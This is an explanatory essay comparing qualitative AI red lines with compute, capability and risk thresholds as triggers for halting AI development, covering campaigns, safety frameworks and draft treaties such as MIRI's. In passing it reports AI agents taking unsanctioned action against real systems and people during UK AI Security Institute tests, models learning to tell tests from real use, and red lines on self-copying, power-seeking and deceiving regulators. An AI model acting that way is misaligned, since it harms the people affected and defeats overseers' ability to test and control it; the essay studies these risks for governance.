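# Qualitative Red Lines and Measurable Thresholds as Triggers for Halting AI Development

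## What is an AI halt trigger, and what makes one measurable?

A halt trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the training or development of advanced AI must stop. Scientists, campaign groups, treaty drafters and AI companies have all proposed such conditions. Some state theirs in words, such as a rule that no AI system may "meaningfully assist" a person who wants to build a weapon. Others use a number, such as an amount of computing or a test score. The choice matters because someone has to judge whether the condition holds, and the developer whose work would stop has an incentive to judge that it does not.

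Many proposals use the term "red lines", which, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), draws on humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute prohibitions. A guest post on the OECD's site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, and certain behaviours of AI systems, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. A red line is a halt trigger only if crossing it requires development to stop.

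A related idea is the threshold, a cutoff on a measured quantity. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds of severe risk, and 16 AI developers promised to say at what point a risk would be intolerable. Companies have since published safety frameworks, policies that tie particular model capabilities to particular precautions. One of those precautions is pausing a model's release, which is a smaller step than stopping its development.

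### How developers build a frontier model, and what a halt would stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. It produces a "base model", and the average error of that model's predictions is its pretraining loss.

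In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant during this stage. He stresses that pretraining loss does not reflect post-training at all.

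Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's published loss curve, although the models were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason step by step before answering. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. Anyone who limits only pretraining or only post-training has to ask how much a developer could still gain from the other.

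*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists three activities a government might need to restrict: training, post-training, and inference, which means running a finished model. If a dangerous model already exists, banning new training runs does little, and the authorities have to control who runs the model. Barnett and colleagues say a halt may also have to cover research into better training methods, because such research lets developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

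### Operations, benchmarks and evaluations

Computing is the easiest thing to count. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 10,000 of these chips for a year, and more in practice, because real training does not keep chips at full speed.

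A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a score. MMLU, a well-known one, is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from chemistry to law, on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers honestly can't score much above 93%. A halt set at 85% would therefore have been triggered in 2023, while an honest model would never trigger one set at 95%.

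Capability evaluation is the wider term for any test of what a model can do, including benchmarks and exercises in which the model works on a long task alone or helps people with one. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or danger afterwards. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use.

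### The parts of a complete trigger

A trigger that leaves nothing to argue about later needs six parts:

- the quantity measured, for example operations, a test score, or the success rate of people who use the model;
- the reference point, meaning what to compare that quantity with (human experts, people working without the model, or nothing at all in the case of a plain count);
- the cutoff;
- the test conditions, such as which version of the model testers examine, how hard they try, and whether the model's safeguards are on;
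- who decides, which covers both who runs the measurement and who rules on the result;
- what follows: which activities stop, how fast, and what would allow them to resume.

Few existing rules have all six. The EU's AI Act comes close on measurement, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. But the test conditions caused disagreement. A recital of the Act counts the computing spent on later improvements such as fine-tuning, whereas Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only around 1%. That reasoning has weakened as post-training has grown. Developers that cross the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report incidents, but the Act does not require them to halt development.

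By contrast, under Pachocki's recent proposal for "common limits", as Kaplan summarises it, AI companies would adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The proposal specifies the quantities to measure, the consequence of reaching a limit and the condition for crossing it, but the companies would still have to agree on the cutoff and the concrete milestone.

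### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold limits the number of operations used in training. A capability threshold limits what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance by requiring that a model not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

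| Type | When someone can check it | Role according to Koessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training, as an estimate from planned chips and time; during and after, as a count | First filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | During training, on unfinished versions; more fully after post-training | Main trigger for further safety measures, including a pause |
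| Risk | As a forecast at any stage, with low reliability; the answer can change after release | Ideal measure, but immature; for now a help in setting capability thresholds |

Quantities further down the table are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Computing is a rough proxy for capability, which is an imperfect proxy for risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself, so a model can cross a risk threshold without changing.

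Other industries use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation has a long record of failures from which to estimate such a rate, but AI has very little comparable data. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company required to stay below a risk threshold can use the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. They suggest giving separate assessors separate parts of the problem, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no one assessor can steer the total. A threshold can also be too narrow in scope, as when a limit on harm within twelve months leaves out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

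Koessler and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. This is persuasive for most regulation, but less so for a halt. A capability test needs a model to test, and by then the dangerous capability may exist and thieves may be able to copy the model. Only a compute threshold can be applied before the training run begins. Compute thresholds are also closer to ready for use. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to defining them, but expect that defining capability thresholds will take significant effort.

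### One sentence in five steps

Almost anyone would agree that "no AI should substantially help build a biological weapon". This rule covers every kind of AI and every kind of weapon-builder, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular model breaks it. The versions below make it more precise one step at a time, using numbers invented for illustration.

Step 1 specifies the people and the outcome by stating that no AI model may enable someone with only basic technical training to create and deploy a biological weapon. Company frameworks already contain capabilities worded much like this, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testers now know whom to recruit, but the rule no longer covers trained biologists or state laboratories, so a model that turns a competent team into an excellent one would not violate it.

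Step 2 adds a reference point by requiring that the model not enable such a person to do more than they could with a search engine and a library. "Help" now means a difference between two situations, which an experiment can detect. The drawback is that the result depends on the comparison chosen. If people in the comparison group may use rival AI models, each new model adds little to what is already available, so every company can pass while the industry as a whole advances. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

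Step 3 replaces the weapon with a harmless exercise. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum describes this design, a form of uplift trial. The substitution makes the test lawful and repeatable, but the test no longer covers whatever the simulation leaves out. The omitted parts may matter most, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it still difficult to assess how far material barriers hold back people who want such weapons.

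Step 4 supplies the remaining parts. A government laboratory tests 200 novices over eight weeks with the model's safeguards switched off, and the developer must stop all further training if the group with the model succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than the group without it. The test gives a yes-or-no result, determined by someone outside the company. But if the model raised success from 1% of novices to 3%, it would triple the success rate and still not trigger a halt. Because the safeguards are off, the test shows what the model could do for someone who had got around its refusals, whereas with them on it would show whether the model refuses to help, which is the OECD post's version of this red line.

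Step 5 removes the novices from the test. Development stops if the model correctly answers more than 80% of a fixed set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Testers can run this in an afternoon, on every unfinished version of the model, and others can repeat it. But nobody in the test is trying to build anything, so its connection to the original worry is a guess that a model with this score could help a person do harm. A developer who obtains the questions can also train the model to answer them incorrectly.

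One more step in the same direction would be a limit on FLOP, from which biology has vanished altogether.

### Two ways for a line to fail

The example shows the first danger, that a precise line misses its purpose. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and heard the same concern about red lines for self-improving AI. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk, one forecasting researcher told them. Another interviewee worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it.

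Development methods also change while a threshold stays fixed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum comment on Anthropic's figures, points out that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training. Those models would not have triggered a halt set at that level, though some advanced the frontier. Developers can also deliberately target the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

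The second danger is a line so vague that nobody can be held to it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many of their thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. For big decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider", and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company might behave better than its score, but an outsider would have no way to tell.

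The OECD post proposes reducing vagueness by agreeing on one case that is clearly acceptable and another that clearly is not, then working through examples until little grey area remains. This is much easier for a red line such as an AI system copying itself without permission, which is an identifiable event, than for "power-seeking". The post's definition of power-seeking depends on the system gaining a "substantially greater capability" to achieve its goals, which reintroduces the original vagueness.

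## How do scientists' statements and campaigns word their red lines?

Five documents by scientists and campaign groups range from open wording to exact figures. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It is run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, and supported by more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. A month later came the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for a conditional ban that drew more than 700 signatures, according to *Pause Advocacy*, a wiki page on the movement. *A Narrow Path* is a plan from ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies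 governments to create AI regulators. PauseAI (2025) wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general models.

The table sets these texts against four of the six parts of a complete trigger.

| Text | Quantity measured | Cutoff | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Five abilities or actions | Only for self-copying, where one copy is enough | National regulators, checked by an international audit | No development or deployment of systems that cross a line |
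| Global Call | Left to negotiators, with ten examples | None | Governments, perhaps with an international verification body | A prohibition, which covers development in two of the ten examples |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | None | Scientists, by "broad scientific consensus" | A ban from the outset, until that consensus exists |
| ControlAI | Computing and "general intelligence benchmarks" | "Certain" thresholds, without figures | National regulators | Safety standards apply |
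| PauseAI | Model size, computing or a test score | Three figures | An international agency | No training unless developers can guarantee safety |

The Beijing statement, the Global Call and PauseAI's proposal contain almost nothing on the other two parts, the reference point and the test conditions.

### The Beijing statement's five lines

IDAIS set out these red lines for AI systems:

- **Self-copying and self-improvement.** No system should be able to do either "without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of "similar or greater abilities" also counts.
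- **Power-seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
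- **Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

Three of these lines concern what a system can do, which testers can examine before release. The power-seeking line concerns behavior instead, so testers have to wait for the system to seek power or stage a situation that might prompt it to. For the weapons line, they need something like an uplift trial.

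Most of the uncertainty comes from four words: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". A $50,000 theft could be serious enough to close a small shop yet go unnoticed at a large bank. "Consistently" suggests repeated trials, but it is unclear whether a system that misled its testers in 30% of them would qualify. "Unduly" is harder still to apply, because it allows some growth in an AI system's power without indicating how much.

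In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two leading developers described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The scientists in Beijing presumably wanted to prevent something like this. But whether those agents crossed the cyberattack line depends on whether they could have caused "serious" losses, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about that.

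Self-copying is an identifiable event, but self-improvement is more gradual, and whether it crosses the line can depend on the word "assistance". Under the Beijing wording, a system that designed its successor with a manager's signature but no human help would cross the line. The Global Call's site gives a similar example, a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", which its organisers credit to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. This version omits assistance and adds "significantly", so a company that fully automated its research could comply by having someone approve each project.

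The red line against deception protects the tests for all the others. It is also the hardest to test, because a system that crossed it would have fooled the people checking, so the evidence would have to come from outside the ordinary evaluations.

IDAIS acknowledged that the lines needed more work, and called for methods to operationalise them before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing one. The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a line. Doubt about whether a model helps "substantially" then favours a halt, whereas it would favour the developer if a regulator had to prove the point. Someone must still decide what is convincing. The statement also calls for governments to register training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", but gives no figures for these. Its only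 number is that at least a third of spending on AI research and development should go to safety.

### "Meaningfully assist" and its relatives

The phrase "meaningfully assist" does not appear in the Beijing statement, the Global Call or PauseAI's proposal. The Call uses "meaningful" to describe human control over AI. Red lines about weapons use other words, and the choice of words affects what each line covers.

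The Beijing phrase "substantially increase" sets a minimum amount of help but does not quantify it. The clause mentions only the design of weapons, so it would not cover a model that helped someone manufacture or release a known pathogen, though the reference to the weapons conventions might cover it. The Global Call's example covers systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" and sets no minimum.

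The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a workshop held in London in December 2025, uses both narrow and broad wording. It describes the danger as systems that can "significantly uplift" people's ability to develop such weapons. The red line that participants discussed is much broader, and forbids responses with information that "can assist malicious actors", which could include information from a chemistry textbook. A delegate at the UN Security Council went further and wanted AI never to lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons, although even a good search engine lowers them slightly. One of the Call's organisers disowned that version.

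Removing the adverb therefore doesn't remove the need for judgement, because the line becomes so wide that regulators would have to decide which violations to ignore. The World Economic Forum (2025) pointed out that a ban on "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is also difficult because effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The same answer might be useless to a novice but supply what a trained chemist was missing.

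The Future Society's report connects a phrase of this type to an experiment only in its discussion of manipulation. Participants suggested uplift trials to find out whether a system can "materially increase" the ability to manipulate others beyond an acceptable threshold, but they did not set the threshold. They also expected disputes over what counts as "material" manipulation and how to prove that a system caused a particular psychological harm.

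### Few of the Call's examples would stop development

The main text of the Global Call urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 but does not specify any. A Q&A on the campaign's site gives ten examples, which the campaign says it does not specifically endorse. Six concern uses of AI, such as social scoring or giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, and four concern the behaviour of AI systems.

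Only two of the ten examples would ban developing a model. One covers systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and the other covers systems that people "cannot" immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of them. The weapons example bans only deployment, and the cyber example bans only "uncontrolled release", so a company could train a model that facilitated the development of a nerve agent, keep it on its own servers and comply with both.

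The clearest halt trigger on the campaign's site is a quotation from OpenAI's safety framework. For models above a critical level of cyber-offence capability, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. The campaign aims to bind companies, but a company wrote its firmest wording and would also write the safeguards that end the halt.

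National rules show the same tendency. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. These jurisdictions' prohibitions address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Only 22% of all the provisions in the study were in binding law.

### PauseAI's three numbers

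PauseAI's approach goes back to an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Sceptics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a system's power.

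PauseAI (2024) turned the phrase into a definition with three conditions, any one of which was enough. The version dated 4 February 2025 kept two of them and changed the third. It covers general AI models that meet at least one of these conditions:

- they have more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable values that training sets;
- their training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act;
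- their capabilities are "expected to exceed a score of 86% on the MMLU benchmark".

In the October 2024 version, the third condition was that capabilities were "expected to exceed GPT-4". The 86% cutoff therefore translates the old reference point into a test score, though it now also includes GPT-4 itself, which scored 86.4%. Leading models had already reached that level when PauseAI adopted the number, so the cutoff was more a demand to stop immediately than a warning line for the future.

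PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* includes the third condition because better training data, algorithms and ways of running a model can make a model dangerous even if it is below the size limit. The condition refers to an expected score because the rule has to apply before training starts, but the proposal does not specify who would forecast the score or how. A separate rule would require an international agency to approve new training runs for models above a much lower size limit, for example a billion parameters.

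These numbers determine which models the pause covers, but the condition for ending it is undefined. The 2025 proposal allows training only if developers can guarantee a system's safety. It does not say what would count as a guarantee, and PauseAI accepts that developers may never be able to give one. PauseAI (2026) adds another undefined condition, under which a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe.

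The *Statement on Superintelligence* is loosely worded about both what it bans and when the ban could end. Its advantage over an ordinary tripwire is that the ban applies from the start, so nobody has to notice when development becomes dangerous, and disagreement among scientists keeps the ban in place. But it covers only work on superintelligence, which The Future Society's report describes as systems much more capable than the best humans in most or all domains, so a developer can claim that its next model falls outside the ban.

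ControlAI's brief for governments uses quantities similar to PauseAI's. Regulators would oversee models above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks", but those models would only have to comply with safety standards, which is a much weaker consequence than a halt.

### The dispute over the Global Call

The Global Call defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its launch started an argument among people who mostly shared its aims. Critics could find no red lines on its page and thought its definition could describe almost any law about AI. They argued that replacing "red lines" with "good governance" would change very little, and the Call would then ask governments to govern AI well by the end of 2026.

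These critics take a red line to be an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed, and they argue that most of the examples fail that test. People already use AI for mass surveillance and impersonation, and current models arguably already help with weapons of mass destruction. Models' ability to copy themselves improves gradually, with no natural place to draw the line. One critic invented three bad red lines in the same style, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial part of the population, to show that almost anything could be worded this way. The worry was that signatories had agreed to very different things and would only find out later.

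The organisers replied that they had kept the text broad on purpose. The core team was unsure how to word particular lines and thought some versions would do more harm than good. They expected that including a specific line would have made the project fail. They left out the word "extinction" because it would have put off most heads of state, and wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. In their view, diplomats should negotiate the lines, and a technical body should then turn them into tests and update the tests as the science develops.

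They also argued that a threshold doesn't have to be natural. Regulators of nuclear power plants and aircraft work with a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000. That limit could have been ten times higher or lower, but having a limit matters more than its exact value.

The organisers have a point about not demanding precision first. Some participants in The Future Society's workshop feared that industry's insistence on "quantifiable evidence" could mean that some harms are never addressed. Although a company can exploit a poor definition to escape a rule, it can also delay the rule by asking for a better definition.

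The comparison with nuclear plants is less convincing because people disagree about what to count in AI, while engineers who disagree over whether a limit should be one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 at least agree on what to count. A technical body could choose a cutoff for a test, but governments would have to decide whether the rule concerns what a model can do or what people do with it, and whether crossing the line stops training. The Call left these political choices open, along with the technical ones.

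The Call's broad support is also less informative than it looks. Its signatories include PauseAI, which wants to stop training beyond roughly the level of GPT-4, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, whose employers have gone far past that level. All of them can support "clear and verifiable" lines because the text leaves open where the lines should be, but their signatures give a negotiator little information about which line they would accept.

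The *Statement on Superintelligence* named a single target and still gathered more than 700 signatures. The comparison with the Call is loose, because the Call's organisers particularly wanted former heads of state and ministers, and got 11 of them. But it suggests that the Call could have named a target and still attracted signatories.

*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, makes the best case for drawing a line even if its position is arbitrary. It predicts no sharp jump between GPT-5 and superintelligence and no big warning shot, so people could pass the point of no return without realising it. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but also a reason to distrust words like "substantially", because each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and none would obviously count as a substantial increase.

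### The workshops and the end-of-2026 deadline

After the launch, the organisers moved on to looking for concrete lines. They held six workshops in five countries within six months. According to the Global Call's site, the same six areas came up "independently" every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
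- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

The six workshops were not fully independent, because the same campaign convened them all and its launch text already mentioned engineered pandemics, manipulation of children and loss of human control. They also agreed only on subjects, not on where to draw the line within each.

The Future Society's London workshop brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, who produced seven areas for red lines, adding AI control of critical infrastructure and a category for human rights and justice. The red lines in its report had notable support but not full consensus. On loss of control, participants discussed an outright ban on models updating their own weights in real time, and thresholds, "yet to be defined", that could justify slowing development or stopping it entirely. They noted that any limit on self-improvement would be politically and technically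 contentious because AI systems already help to build AI systems. They broadly preferred small steps through existing coalitions and laws to waiting for an ambitious treaty, although the Call had asked for an international agreement within 15 months.

Some of the wording has become more precise since the launch. The cyber example originally referred only to agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". It now includes AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws so fast that it "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Testers could in principle measure this by comparing how long an attack takes with how long defenders need to fix the flaw. A newer example on persuasion has a reference point because it applies to abilities that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels".

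The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Under its more modest list of next steps, a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement launching them, would have counted as progress by that date.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement names no condition for using those tools. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that in September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification.

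Governments came closest to the Call's demand later that month with a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it with the European Commission. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), it asks UN members to consider a new body that would, among other tasks, "convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed-upon thresholds". This resembles a trigger, but nobody has yet agreed on the thresholds, and crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than an automatic halt. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. At the General Assembly that week, US President Donald Trump said that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI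 safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the leaders' speeches, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. The Global Call's organisers had declined to put any particular red line in the Call, but a year later they chose one to campaign for. *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), which they published jointly with that group on 24 September, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

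By early December governments had not reached the agreement the Call had sought. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His timeline would end almost eleven months after the Call's deadline.

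## What do draft treaties write into the trigger clause?

If states take up Guterres's request, they can draw on the wording of several treaties that researchers have drafted since 2023 to limit the training of advanced AI. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals of this kind are still conceptual or in early negotiation. Most of the drafts put a numerical threshold in the clause that stops a training run, and all of them leave something for a person to judge.

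### Three training limits and a chip count

One of the most complete drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and explains the reasoning after each article.

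The agreement bans the development of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI so far above human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody could safely test a model for that ability, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then only has to show that a training run exceeded a numerical limit.

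There are four numbers:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance and submit to monitoring.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the agreement bans post-training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans any training run.
- Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

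The chip count helps enforce the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, run at a realistic but optimistic speed, would need 7.3 days to reach the reporting line of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore pass the reporting line unnoticed. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is less protected, because the same chips at that speed would reach it in about ten weeks.

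The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24. The drafters expected models below the line to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They put the reporting line at 10^22 because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall them. Governments could still stop companies from modifying them heavily. The drafters describe all these figures as guesses that need further study.

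Much of the remaining text prevents developers from relabelling their work. "Training run" includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Because chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, the agreement counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the plain total of operations, so a developer cannot halve its count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work together on a task or are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second.

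### Why compute stands in for capability

Scher and colleagues say they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities" of the finished system. They limit training compute instead because a halt has to take effect before a dangerous model exists, and nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. *The Closing Window* (2026), which bases its plan for restraint on MIRI's compute thresholds, argues that containing a dangerous model could be prohibitively difficult and that never training it would be far easier.

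The substitution works only if computing and capability go together. So far, models that take more computing to train have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add a practical argument that recurs across the proposals they reviewed: computing is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Very few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. Finally, Scher and colleagues point out that treaties often use numerical caps, which prevent disputes between governments over "differing interpretations of qualitative language".

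The weakest step is the link between computing and capability. Scaling laws are observed regularities, and a given amount of computing yields more capability each year as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as training, so its numerical limit on training depends on a qualitative limit on research. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the research restrictions cover training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. A research controls division decides whether a new method would do either.

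How easily computing can be detected also depends on how low the limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot AI data centres with around 10,000 H100s or more, mainly from their cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. MIRI's cluster limit is more than 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find. At the speed its drafters assume, a container with 100 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold in about four months.

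Inspectors would therefore need sales records, informants and whistleblowers to find small clusters, and Scher and colleagues accept that a limit of 16 chips is "likely to be challenging". Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate rests on a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The search also gets easier if governments track every new chip from the factory, because they then only have to find chips that were already hidden when the treaty began. Still, all the drafts face a trade-off, because a lower limit leaves more margin for error about capability but is harder to enforce.

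### "Worrisome" capabilities

MIRI's agreement allows training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with permission, which depends more on qualitative conditions than on compute. The developer must show its training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that the agreement creates, and may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing.

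If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can also order a pause of a run that is under way, or of a whole class of runs, until "it deems it safe" to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome", name a test or set a time limit. MIRI's *Summary* describes the trigger even more loosely, saying the agency can pause a run "if alarmed by its findings".

This open wording matters less than it would in a rule without numbers, because all runs above 10^24 are already illegal and a disagreement about what is worrisome can affect only smaller ones. But the numerical limit also leaves room for judgement, since the director-general can authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities" that the director-general considers safe.

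Vetoes also weaken the pause power. The United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each can veto any decision of the agency. The draft does not exempt pause orders, so either government could apparently cancel a pause that affected its own companies. An inspector from the rival country can refuse to let a run start, but the draft gives the inspector no separate power to stop it later.

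An earlier version of the draft uses almost the same numbers but gives the decisions to quite different people. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up an agency under a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold a seat, elected states hold the other ten, and most decisions need only a majority. A training run counts as approved if the agency neither responds within 30 days nor asks for more time. Under the later version, a run cannot start until both inspectors have signed, so a staff shortage at the agency would delay runs that could go ahead under the earlier version.

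### "Unacceptable risk" as judged by safety institutes

Scholefield and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, and their co-author Martin propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which a developer that crosses a compute threshold must accept audits of its models, security and risk management. Crossing the threshold does not halt development. The treaty gives no figure for the threshold. AI safety institutes such as the UK's would choose it, revise it and decide how to count operations.

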